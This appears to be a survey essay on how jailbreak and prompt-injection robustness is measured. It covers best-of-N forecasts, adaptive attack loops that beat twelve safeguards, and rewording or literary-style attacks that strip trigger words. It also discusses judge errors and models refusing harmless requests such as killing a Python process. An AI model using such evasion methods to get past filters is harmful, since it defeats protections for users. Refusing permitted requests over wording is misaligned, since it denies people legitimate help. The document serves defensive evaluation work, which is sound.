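Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, all drawn from the same distribution, without attackers who adapt. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They expect the line to continue that far, but they have checked only the first half of that range on a logarithmic scale.

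### Mean success and success at least once

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report attack success rates both as a share of attempts and as a share of requests. Their method trains a model on answers it generates during training, guided by a copy of itself that has safety instructions. They compared it with an earlier method that uses a fixed set of the model's own safe answers. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 159 HarmBench requests.

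| Attack | Training | Mean ASR over all attempts | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak templates written by people | Earlier method | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | New method | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Repeated search by another model | Earlier method | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Repeated search by another model | New method | 12.8% | 15.7% |

With the earlier training, 98.6% of attempts with the human-written templates failed, yet at least one template worked on 144 of the 159 requests. The new training lowered the average success rate by only 0.7 percentage points, but the model resisted every template on 46 more requests. The attempts used different templates, so these results measure the effect of having many attacks available, not the effect of resending one prompt.

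The two kinds of attack use different numbers of attempts, so only figures within the same kind are comparable. For the human-written templates, the new method's results imply at least about 80 attempts per request, because each success can add at most one request to the last column. The mean in the third column applies to an attacker who must choose one template at random, and the figure in the fourth applies to one who has time to try them all.

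The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. In three of the paper's twenty comparisons, one training method had the lower mean while the other had fewer requests with at least one success. On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, for instance, the new method raised the mean for human-written templates from 26.1% to 31.5% but lowered the share of requests with at least one success from 100% to 96.9%.

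### Where the ten-attempt figure comes from

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states in the highlights of its second update, published in November 2025, that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The body of the update makes a narrower claim, about prompt injection. In the accompanying chart, which uses developers' reported results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over that period.

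Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card and trace its data to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues. That paper describes a public competition to elicit policy violations from AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers selected 4,700 high-quality attacks from the entries, covering 44 deployment settings and 44 forbidden behaviours, and tried them on 19 models. Most of the agents showed nearly all the forbidden behaviours after roughly 10 to 100 attack attempts at each.

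The ten-attempt figure therefore applies to agents and attacks with a good chance of working. It doesn't show that half of all requests for dangerous information succeed within ten attempts, or that a beginner with no collection of attacks would do as well. The figure is also more than a year old. If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of success within ten would imply an average of at least 6.7% per attempt, which would look far less alarming on its own.

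Such conversions are rough, and developers don't always publish the results that would make them unnecessary. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included prompt injection scores but did not show how success rates changed over repeated attempts.

### How far a forecast can extend

Every forecast for large N depends on requests that have not yet produced a success. A few hundred attempts can't distinguish a request with a p of one in 100,000 from one with a p of zero, but over a million attempts the first would almost certainly succeed at least once and the second never would. The Beta model deals with this by assuming a shape for the lower tail of p. If some requests can never succeed, the measured curve will level off below 100%. Otherwise, in any finite set, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded will eventually fall exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest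 p.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow a clean power law. Earlier work reported a change from a power law to exponential behaviour at large N, which the paper finds consistent with the limited size of the datasets. With 159 requests, the end of the curve depends on a few difficult ones. Feng and colleagues also caution that a and b describe one dataset under one combination of attack, model and judge, so a forecast may not hold for other requests. Within those conditions, their tests support extending the curve about tenfold or twentyfold, but not to millions of attempts.

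The attempts also have to be independent. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by reporting the median number of distinct responses per request, divided by N. A value near 1 rules out simple duplication, although different wordings of the same refusal also count as distinct.

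Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, it would have a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 1,000 attempts, even if every answer is harmless. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason. In the Beta method, p includes the judge's decision, so the method forecasts what the judge will flag, including the judge's errors.

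### What limits the number of attempts

The forecasts by Feng and colleagues assume that attackers can keep making attempts, but providers can limit how often an account sends requests or close it after suspicious ones. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of a success before the ban is

p / [p + (1 − p)q].

With p = 1% and q = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%, compared with 63% for 100 uninterrupted attempts. An attacker who could open five independent accounts would raise it to about 60%. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the provider detects attempts and how hard it is for the attacker to return, neither of which a violation rate measures. The resources needed for each attempt also limit N.

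None of these controls applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. They are also weaker against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. An attacker who sends one malicious email to a thousand people gets a thousand attempts, and closing the recipients' accounts would punish the victims.

A limit on attempts gives attackers more reason to learn from each reply. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven models, while revised ones succeeded on about 31% to 95% within 64 attempts.

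## What happens when an attacker adapts to the safeguard?

An adaptive attacker can use a model's replies and knowledge of how its safeguards work. That knowledge is harder to get than replies, which come with every attempt, but security engineers usually assume that attackers have it.

The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designs tend to leak because many people build and use them, and replacing a design takes much longer than changing a key.

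Most safeguards for language models have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Their developers describe them in papers and sometimes release them for anyone to download. Even an attacker who knows nothing about a safeguard can send it inputs and see what gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They accept that a safeguard, like a cipher, may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, which rules out a safeguard that a cluster of processors can defeat in 24 hours.

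### The precedent in image classification

Researchers had already learned from image classifiers that a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Programs usually find these changes by following the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

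Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine safeguards from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. Standard attacks, which rely on the gradient, then failed even though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers designed attacks that worked around this problem and broke six of the seven safeguards completely and the other partly, without exceeding the limits each safeguard's developers had set on changes to an image.

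Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen safeguards they examined. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of an unprotected classifier. They chose the safeguards to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field.

In both studies, the safeguards had passed tougher tests than a fixed list of altered images. Developers had optimised attacks against their own models, and by 2020 nearly all of them described their attacks as adaptive, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues found that many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier safeguard, without redesigning it for the new one.

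The two safeguards at ICLR 2018 that didn't depend on broken gradients both used adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The more successful, by Madry and colleagues, classified 47% of attacked images correctly. Four of the broken safeguards, tested on the same image collection with the same limit on changes, managed 9% or less. Its training solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

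where θ stands for the model's weights, L for its error, x for an image and δ for a change within the limit. As the weights change, a program searches again for the most damaging δ, so training always targets the model's current weaknesses. If developers instead train on changes they collected in advance, the "max" disappears from the formula. The model can learn to resist those particular changes while staying vulnerable to others very close to them.

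The second safeguard is closer to that weaker kind of training. Its developers generated their strongest attacks against an earlier model and used only a quick, one-step attack on the model they were training. It kept 15% accuracy, although attackers were allowed changes only about half as large as those used against the first safeguard. The two safeguards may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Athalye and colleagues point out that even the better method mainly protects against the kind of change used in training.

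This approach is hard to apply to language models. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients are less useful for text because it consists of discrete units, and that language models have no agreed limit like the one on pixel changes. The search also takes a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise about 20 short fragments of text for a single attack. Training would have to repeat this search many times. Developers more often train on existing attacks.

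### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores how close each came to success, selects the most promising, and updates the method of producing new ones. The researchers use four kinds of search: following gradients, training an attacking model with reinforcement learning, having a language model vary promising inputs in an evolutionary search, and asking people to find attacks.

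A simple model of selection shows how quickly this loop leaves the benchmark distribution. Let Q₀ be the distribution of the attacker's first inputs and s(x) the score of input x. If each turn keeps inputs in proportion to their scores, then after t turns

Q_t(x) is proportional to Q₀(x) × s(x)^t.

The average score after the first turn is

E[s²] / E[s] = E[s] + Var(s) / E[s],

with the expectations and the variance taken over Q₀. If s is the chance of a violating response and Q₀ is the benchmark distribution D, then a benchmark estimates E[s], while the attacker's gain also depends on the variance. The gain is largest when a few inputs are much better than the rest.

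Suppose one input in 1,000 from D scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The high-scoring inputs make up 0.9% of the total after one turn, 7.5% after two, 42% after three and 87% after four. By then they are almost 870 times as common as in D. Real attacks can move further from D, because the update step also creates inputs that D would never produce.

The formula also implies that the loop fails when every input gets the same score, because the variance is then zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. A successful attack may still exist, as with the missing gradients in image classifiers. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports this problem. Its automated attacker received no signal it could use to improve, and the paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It limits its claims to static attacks.

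In a pilot study for AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues report that PRISM Eval, a company whose tool optimises jailbreaks against a particular model, raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps while keeping them varied. Techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others, so no single static list would be the hardest test for every model. Ghosh and colleagues, who include members of PRISM Eval, call the analysis preliminary and don't say how many prompts or which system the percentages refer to. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence for any particular success rate than for the broader finding that a few revisions can make a large difference.

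### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the largest comparison of static and adaptive attacks on language-model safeguards. It tested twelve safeguards from four families, and its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Family | Safeguards | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark trusted text, repeat the user's request after untrusted material, or add an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks |
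| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to screen what goes into or comes out of the model |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel, MELON | Run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about |

The paper distinguishes three levels of attacker access: the model's full internals, its outputs with their probabilities, or its outputs alone. Gradient methods need the full internals, while the other kinds of search can work with just the outputs.

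The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each safeguard. For four of the twelve safeguards, they used reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. On HarmBench requests, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. A gradient method reached 96% against RPO. StruQ failed in every case they tested. DataSentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacker got past it every time and made the model perform an unassigned task with over 80% accuracy.

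They tested the other eight safeguards with evolutionary search and human testers in AgentDojo, an environment where an AI agent encounters hidden instructions while doing office tasks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a share of 80 scenarios, first for a static attack from AgentDojo and then for the search, which had up to 800 queries per scenario. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is itself a model.

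| Added safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
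| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added safeguard. The search succeeded on 47% to 81% of the same scenarios. The eight static scores were identical, so they provided no basis for choosing a safeguard for that model.

MetaSecAlign's static ASR on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. (The table's 5% comes from the 80 scenarios used here.) Its developers trained it from Llama 3.3 70B, which had an ASR of 35% under the static attack and 100% under the search. Their training stopped most of the static attacks but lowered the adaptive ASR by only four percentage points. It also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

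In the paper's best-known comparison, attack success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rises from about 1% with static attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones, but these figures depend on the model. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which was already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded on 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. The high adaptive rates also don't hold for GPT-5 Mini.

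MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Keeping this check secret stopped some attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, but most still succeeded. The search succeeded on 76% of scenarios without information about the check, and on 95% with full knowledge of its design.

### Human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the safeguards. Participants wrote the hidden instructions, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read them, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a safeguard was present, so they could adapt only to what they saw.

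The human participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

The collective figure counts a scenario as a success if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people attempted each one. The search had one run at each, with no restart if it got stuck. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result shows that a crowd of people can find attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical person is better than the search.

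Success rates per submission were much lower. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON. An attacker with one attempt would be much less likely to succeed, although the crowd still succeeded. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Participants chose which challenges to attempt and how often, so these differences may reflect who took part as well as the safeguard's effect.

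### How far the results reach

One objection is that real attackers have less time, money and access. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit computing power, and they say they wanted to know whether a safeguard works, not how hard it is to break. Their success rates therefore don't show how much effort an attack takes. But the attacks often needed few queries. Across the table's 24 combinations of model and safeguard, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, and each query required work by a strong model that proposed new inputs. Even so, many attackers could manage tens of queries.

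The search also had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, though a deployed system might hide the score. Having the score makes the scoring step easier because the attacker can tell a near miss from a complete failure. Hiding it could slow an attacker down, but three of the four filters are available to download, so an attacker could run a copy and read the score. Human participants beat filters without seeing any scores.

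A more serious problem is that the static and adaptive attacks differ in two ways. The static attack is one fixed text, whereas the search could send up to 800 queries and learn from the replies. Some of the increase could have come from the extra attempts alone, so the table doesn't measure the effect of adaptation on its own. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to send 800 varied inputs without feedback and compare the results. The reinforcement-learning attack on DataSentinel provides some evidence that learning matters. Its scores were uniformly low at first, then rose sharply once the attacker had found a few partial successes to refine. The distinction may matter little to a defender, since an attacker can use both advantages.

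The results also suggest that safeguards can help. Spotlighting reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point difference is too large to come from the choice of scenarios alone, although the search's results also vary considerably from run to run. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. They also say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

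PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. With PromptGuard, the agent still completed 72% of them, but the filter let 94% of the adaptive attacks through. A stricter filter can stop more attacks by blocking more legitimate material, so a lower ASR doesn't necessarily mean the filter is better at distinguishing attacks from legitimate material.

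Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers aren't necessarily comparable across safeguards, because they used different benchmarks and different attacks. Success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard therefore don't show which is stronger. Choosing a suitable attack for each safeguard is still appropriate for studying the worst case, since a real attacker would do the same. Later papers sometimes overstate the results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, describes success rates above 90% against all twelve safeguards, when the original claims this only for most.

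The "twelve out of twelve" result doesn't cover every known defense against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

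The study shows that a safeguard can score close to zero on static attacks and still fail in most scenarios against an attacker who adapts. One such counterexample would be enough to refute the general inference from low static scores to robustness against adaptive attacks, and the study provides several, from different families. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automatic judges are an unlikely explanation. They also treat a safeguard's survival of their own search as necessary but not sufficient for calling it robust.

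### Safeguards and tests in 2026

Later work has mostly supported the distinction between static and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive one for seven of the same safeguards on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. It also concluded that static benchmarks overestimate robustness. Some developers now build an adaptive attacker for each model they protect. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for instance, used reinforcement learning to train separate attackers against protected and unprotected versions of each model.

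Safeguards that don't depend on the model's own judgment have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets against an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

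Such a check works well for secrets, because a program can search for known text. A check for dangerous advice would be much harder to write, because such advice can take too many forms to list. The 15,000 attacks also weren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the rule of three doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate.

The evidence for systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model has a similar gap. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for CaMeL and for Progent, which enforces rules about the actions an agent may take. The attacker knows those rules and can try to exploit them, falsify the source of information, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The paper leaves open whether the systems would still prevent nearly all attacks, but argues that such a result would be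 evidence that they are meaningfully stronger than earlier safeguards.

Models' own resistance to attacks may also be improving, but it still depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget tested.

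## Do models refuse the harmful request or the way the benchmark words it?

Some attacks succeed by keeping the harmful goal and changing only how the request expresses it, which raises doubts about benchmarks as well as models. If test prompts nearly always state their harm in stock phrases, a model that reacts to the phrases will score the same as one that recognises the harm. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes occur together so regularly that the results can't show which one produced them.

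A model could refuse every prompt that contains an alarming phrase and answer all the others. Its violation rate would then be the share of harmful prompts without such a phrase. That rate would be 1% on a benchmark where 99% of the harmful prompts contain an alarming phrase, but 80% on attackers' requests if only 20% of them do.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for this problem in AdvBench and HarmBench. They first identified the most common words and short phrases in the two benchmarks. Many were alarming in themselves, such as "steal confidential information", while others, such as "without getting caught", become alarming next to a harmful request.

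They then measured how similar the prompts were. A program represented the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers and scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 for a perfect match. A prompt counted as unique if it scored below a chosen threshold against every other prompt. At 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had at least one near-identical partner, and over 11% still had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, though 16% of its prompts were duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of a matching sample of maths problems.

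The comparison with maths problems probably exaggerates the difference. Safety prompts often begin with the same few words, which Golchin and Wetter acknowledge can inflate similarity scores, while maths problems vary in their names, objects and quantities. There is also no agreed threshold for calling two prompts duplicates. The matches at 0.95 and 0.99 are harder to explain by format alone. When Golchin and Wetter merged AdvBench prompts that were at least 0.9 similar, 207 of the 520 remained. For a model that refuses all 207, treated as independent prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.4%, compared with 0.6% for 520.

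### Removing the overt wording

Golchin and Wetter next had GPT-5.1 rewrite the prompts to remove the overt wording while keeping the intent. They sent both versions to ten models and measured the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of prompts that succeed with one attempt each. They added StrongREJECT, a 2024 collection of forbidden requests, to check whether the effect held for prompts they hadn't used to develop the method.

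| Prompt collection | Prompts used | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

ASR rose sharply for every model. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench prompts, but the reworded ones succeeded 81% of the time. On HarmBench, its ASR went from 0.5%, tied for the lowest of the ten models, to 89%, the highest. The table covers only a single rewording. When the researchers simulated an attacker who adapts, by letting GPT-5.1 revise failed prompts over two to four more rounds, every model's ASR reached at least 90%.

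Four of the ten models date from 2024 and are now outdated. The others include Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 5.1. Golchin and Wetter turned reasoning off or kept it low where they could, so the results don't show how well the same models would do if they reasoned more before answering.

The paper concludes that triggering language largely drives refusals and that real attackers rarely use it. The second claim is plausible, but the paper doesn't support it with a collection of real attacks. Some people do ask for harmful things bluntly, and AILuminate's "naive" user represents them, so a low violation rate on blunt requests is useful information about that group. The paper also suggests that developers' internal tests share the weakness, but it infers this from the models' published safety claims and its own results, without access to those tests.

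Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells data and labelling services to AI developers and could benefit if those developers decided that public prompt collections were inadequate. *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026), a company article, called for better benchmarks and for tests that reflect realistic misuse. The paper includes its instructions and settings, so people without that commercial interest can repeat the experiment.

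### Changing the literary style

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), a second group of researchers, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, found a similar effect with prompts from AILuminate. They used DeepSeek V3.2 to rewrite harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles, aiming to preserve each request's goal and hazard category. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and the researchers tested 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each attack was a single message.

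The original prompts had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.84%, measured as a share of responses. The ASRs for the five styles ranged from 36.83% to 64.68%, and were 55.14% combined. The paper's headline figure is an "overall" ASR of 55.75%, which can't include the original prompts because they would bring the average below 55.14%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

The differences between models were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 81.0%. Some models evidently still refuse most of the requests when the style changes. A low rate of unsafe answers on the original prompts did not distinguish these models from the others, since the average for all 31 was below 4%.

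For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the average ASR was 57.47%, the highest of three broad risk groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no failures on these prompts, while DeepSeek V3.2 failed on 90.7%. Judging by the published percentages, each model got about 45 weapons prompts. By the rule of three, no failures in 45 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and more if several prompts are versions of the same request.

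The new styles raised the attack success rate far more than the known jailbreak techniques in MLCommons' draft benchmark, which increased the violation rate from 11% to 19%. Models may have had more training against the known techniques than against the new styles. The two studies also used different models and judges, which may explain some of the difference.

Style may not be the main cause either. In a small test of poetic prompts on one model, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit vocabulary affected refusals more consistently than verse form did.

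### Do the reworded requests still ask for the same harm?

Rewording can make a request less harmful. If a request for instructions becomes a request for a general description, an answer may be acceptable, and counting it as a successful attack would be a mistake. Neither study reports separately checking whether the rewording preserved the prompts' original goals.

Golchin and Wetter checked this indirectly by having GPT-5.1, which had also reworded the prompts, judge the responses. It was given a description of the original harmful intent and told to rate any answer that didn't serve that intent as safer. An attack with a reworded prompt counted as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and practical, while for the original prompts an unsafe answer was enough. However, a judge that has been given the harmful goal may read it into an ambiguous answer.

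*DARWIN* (2026), which develops jailbreaks and filters together, separately tests whether a disguised prompt preserves the intent of the original goal. Its judge compares the two and may not use the goal to fill in anything missing from the prompt. Partial or doubtful matches count as failures.

Three human experts also rated 100 of the responses in Golchin and Wetter's study. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts' majority on safety for 90% of the responses and on practicality for 94%. Pairs of experts agreed less often, averaging 82% on safety and 77.33% on practicality. If all three experts rated every response, these averages imply that they were not unanimous on safety for 27 responses and on practicality for 34.

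The paper treats the judge's higher figures as evidence that the judge can reliably replace experts, but the comparison favours the judge because a majority of three experts is more stable than one person's opinion, and so easier to agree with. With 27 disagreements about safety, each expert would have matched the majority 91% of the time on average, partly because the expert's own vote counts towards it.

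Most answers to the reworded prompts were also unsafe, which makes it easier for a judge to reach high agreement with the experts. If the experts' majority had rated 85% of the sample unsafe, a judge that rated every answer unsafe would have agreed with them 85% of the time. Golchin and Wetter cite this imbalance as a reason for reporting plain agreement instead of a measure that corrects for chance. But plain agreement is also hard to interpret when one verdict is much more common than the other.

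The judging in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark is weaker. Galisai and colleagues used the majority verdict of three models, all among the 31 they tested. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had also rewritten the prompts. The judges received only the response, so they couldn't check whether it answered the original request. Their instructions were to classify uncertain cases as unsafe. This rule probably raised the rate of unsafe verdicts more for rewritten prompts than for the originals, because a long answer in an unusual style is harder to classify than a plain refusal. People reviewed responses that the judges had flagged as uncertain, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judges.

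### Would the answers help a wrongdoer?

An answer can break a benchmark's rules and still be useless because its details are wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge that searches the web to check whether each step of an answer is correct and whether the steps are in a workable order. They applied it to samples of responses that earlier research had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of four public benchmarks, the judge reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of these responses as invalid.

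Wu and colleagues also collected 154 responses in which models pretended to cooperate while deliberately giving inaccurate information. Five existing judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successes. The new judge counted 42% as successes, so its verdicts are not a perfect standard either. They offer it as an addition to tests of refusal, because a model that tries to help with a harmful request has failed even if it gets the details wrong.

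Golchin and Wetter's practicality rating addresses part of this problem. It covers whether the details would transfer to the real world, but not whether they are correct. Even if half of their successes on HarmBench were invalid, the mean ASR would be about 40% after rewording, compared with at most 10.55% before, so errors on that scale wouldn't remove the difference between the two wordings. Inaccurate answers could still make the increase in danger much smaller than the increase in ASR.

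### Refusing harmless requests

Models that react to wording may also refuse safe requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model may refuse because of the word "kill." XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was an early benchmark for such mistakes. It contained safe prompts with unsafe-looking words, and unsafe prompts for contrast, and showed that models of that period often refused the safe ones.

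*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without alarming words. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones from XSTest and from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Request | Refusal rate with alarming words | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

Among prompts without alarming words, the refusal rate was 92 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Adding alarming words to harmless prompts raised the rate by 51 points. The paper concludes that refusals depend mainly on harm and, to a lesser extent, on wording.

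This result doesn't necessarily contradict Golchin and Wetter, because the two studies removed different things. The AdvBench prompts in the right-hand column lack certain trigger words but can still state a harmful aim openly. They are also public, so models may have learned in training to refuse similar prompts. The reworded prompts in *Intent Laundering* are less direct and less familiar. The table therefore rules out a simple word filter as an explanation for the refusals, but it doesn't show that models recognise harmful requests however they are worded.

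Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, made much smaller changes. They tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one alarming word in a prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm. On harmless prompts that the models had refused, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a neutral word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points, so changing an arbitrary word can't explain the effect.

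The same kind of substitution lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. Harmful answers rose by at most 4 points, so a fall in refusals is a poor measure of how much more harm a model does. Zhang and colleagues used language models, not people, to check that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

They also found no suitable synonym for the alarming word in about a quarter of the harmful prompts, because the word named the harm itself. Such words are evidence of what a user wants, and a good safeguard should take them into account. But a model that gives them too much weight may refuse a harmless request that contains one or answer a harmful request that doesn't.

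Adding an unrelated alarming word raised refusals by 10 to 49 points on harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, although the requests hadn't changed. So a benchmark writer could make a model look safer by choosing more alarming words for the same requests.

Training can directly make a model's refusals depend on wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with 256 harmful requests. The researchers added an explicit refusal only to answers whose requests contained one chosen word, such as "steal", and left the other answers with only an explanation. The trained models complied less often with harmless requests containing that word, while their answers to other harmless requests changed little. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models refused harmless phrases less often as rewording made the phrases less similar to the harmful training requests.

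### What a proper control would need

Neither Golchin and Wetter nor Galisai and colleagues tested harmless requests that they had reworded in the same way. With such requests, the refusal rate R could answer two separate questions:

Effect of rewording on harmful requests = R(harmful, original) − R(harmful, reworded)

Effect of harm after rewording = R(harmful, reworded) − R(harmless, reworded)

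Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in their original wording and 15% after rewording. If it refuses none of the reworded harmless requests, it can still tell some harmful requests from harmless ones. If it also refuses 15% of the reworded harmless requests, it can no longer tell them apart. We can't tell from the current results which case applies.

The harmless requests would also test the judge. If the judge marked 10% of the answers to them as unsafe, some of the attack successes on harmful requests would probably be false alarms too. This matters most for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, whose judges couldn't see the request and had to treat doubtful answers as unsafe.

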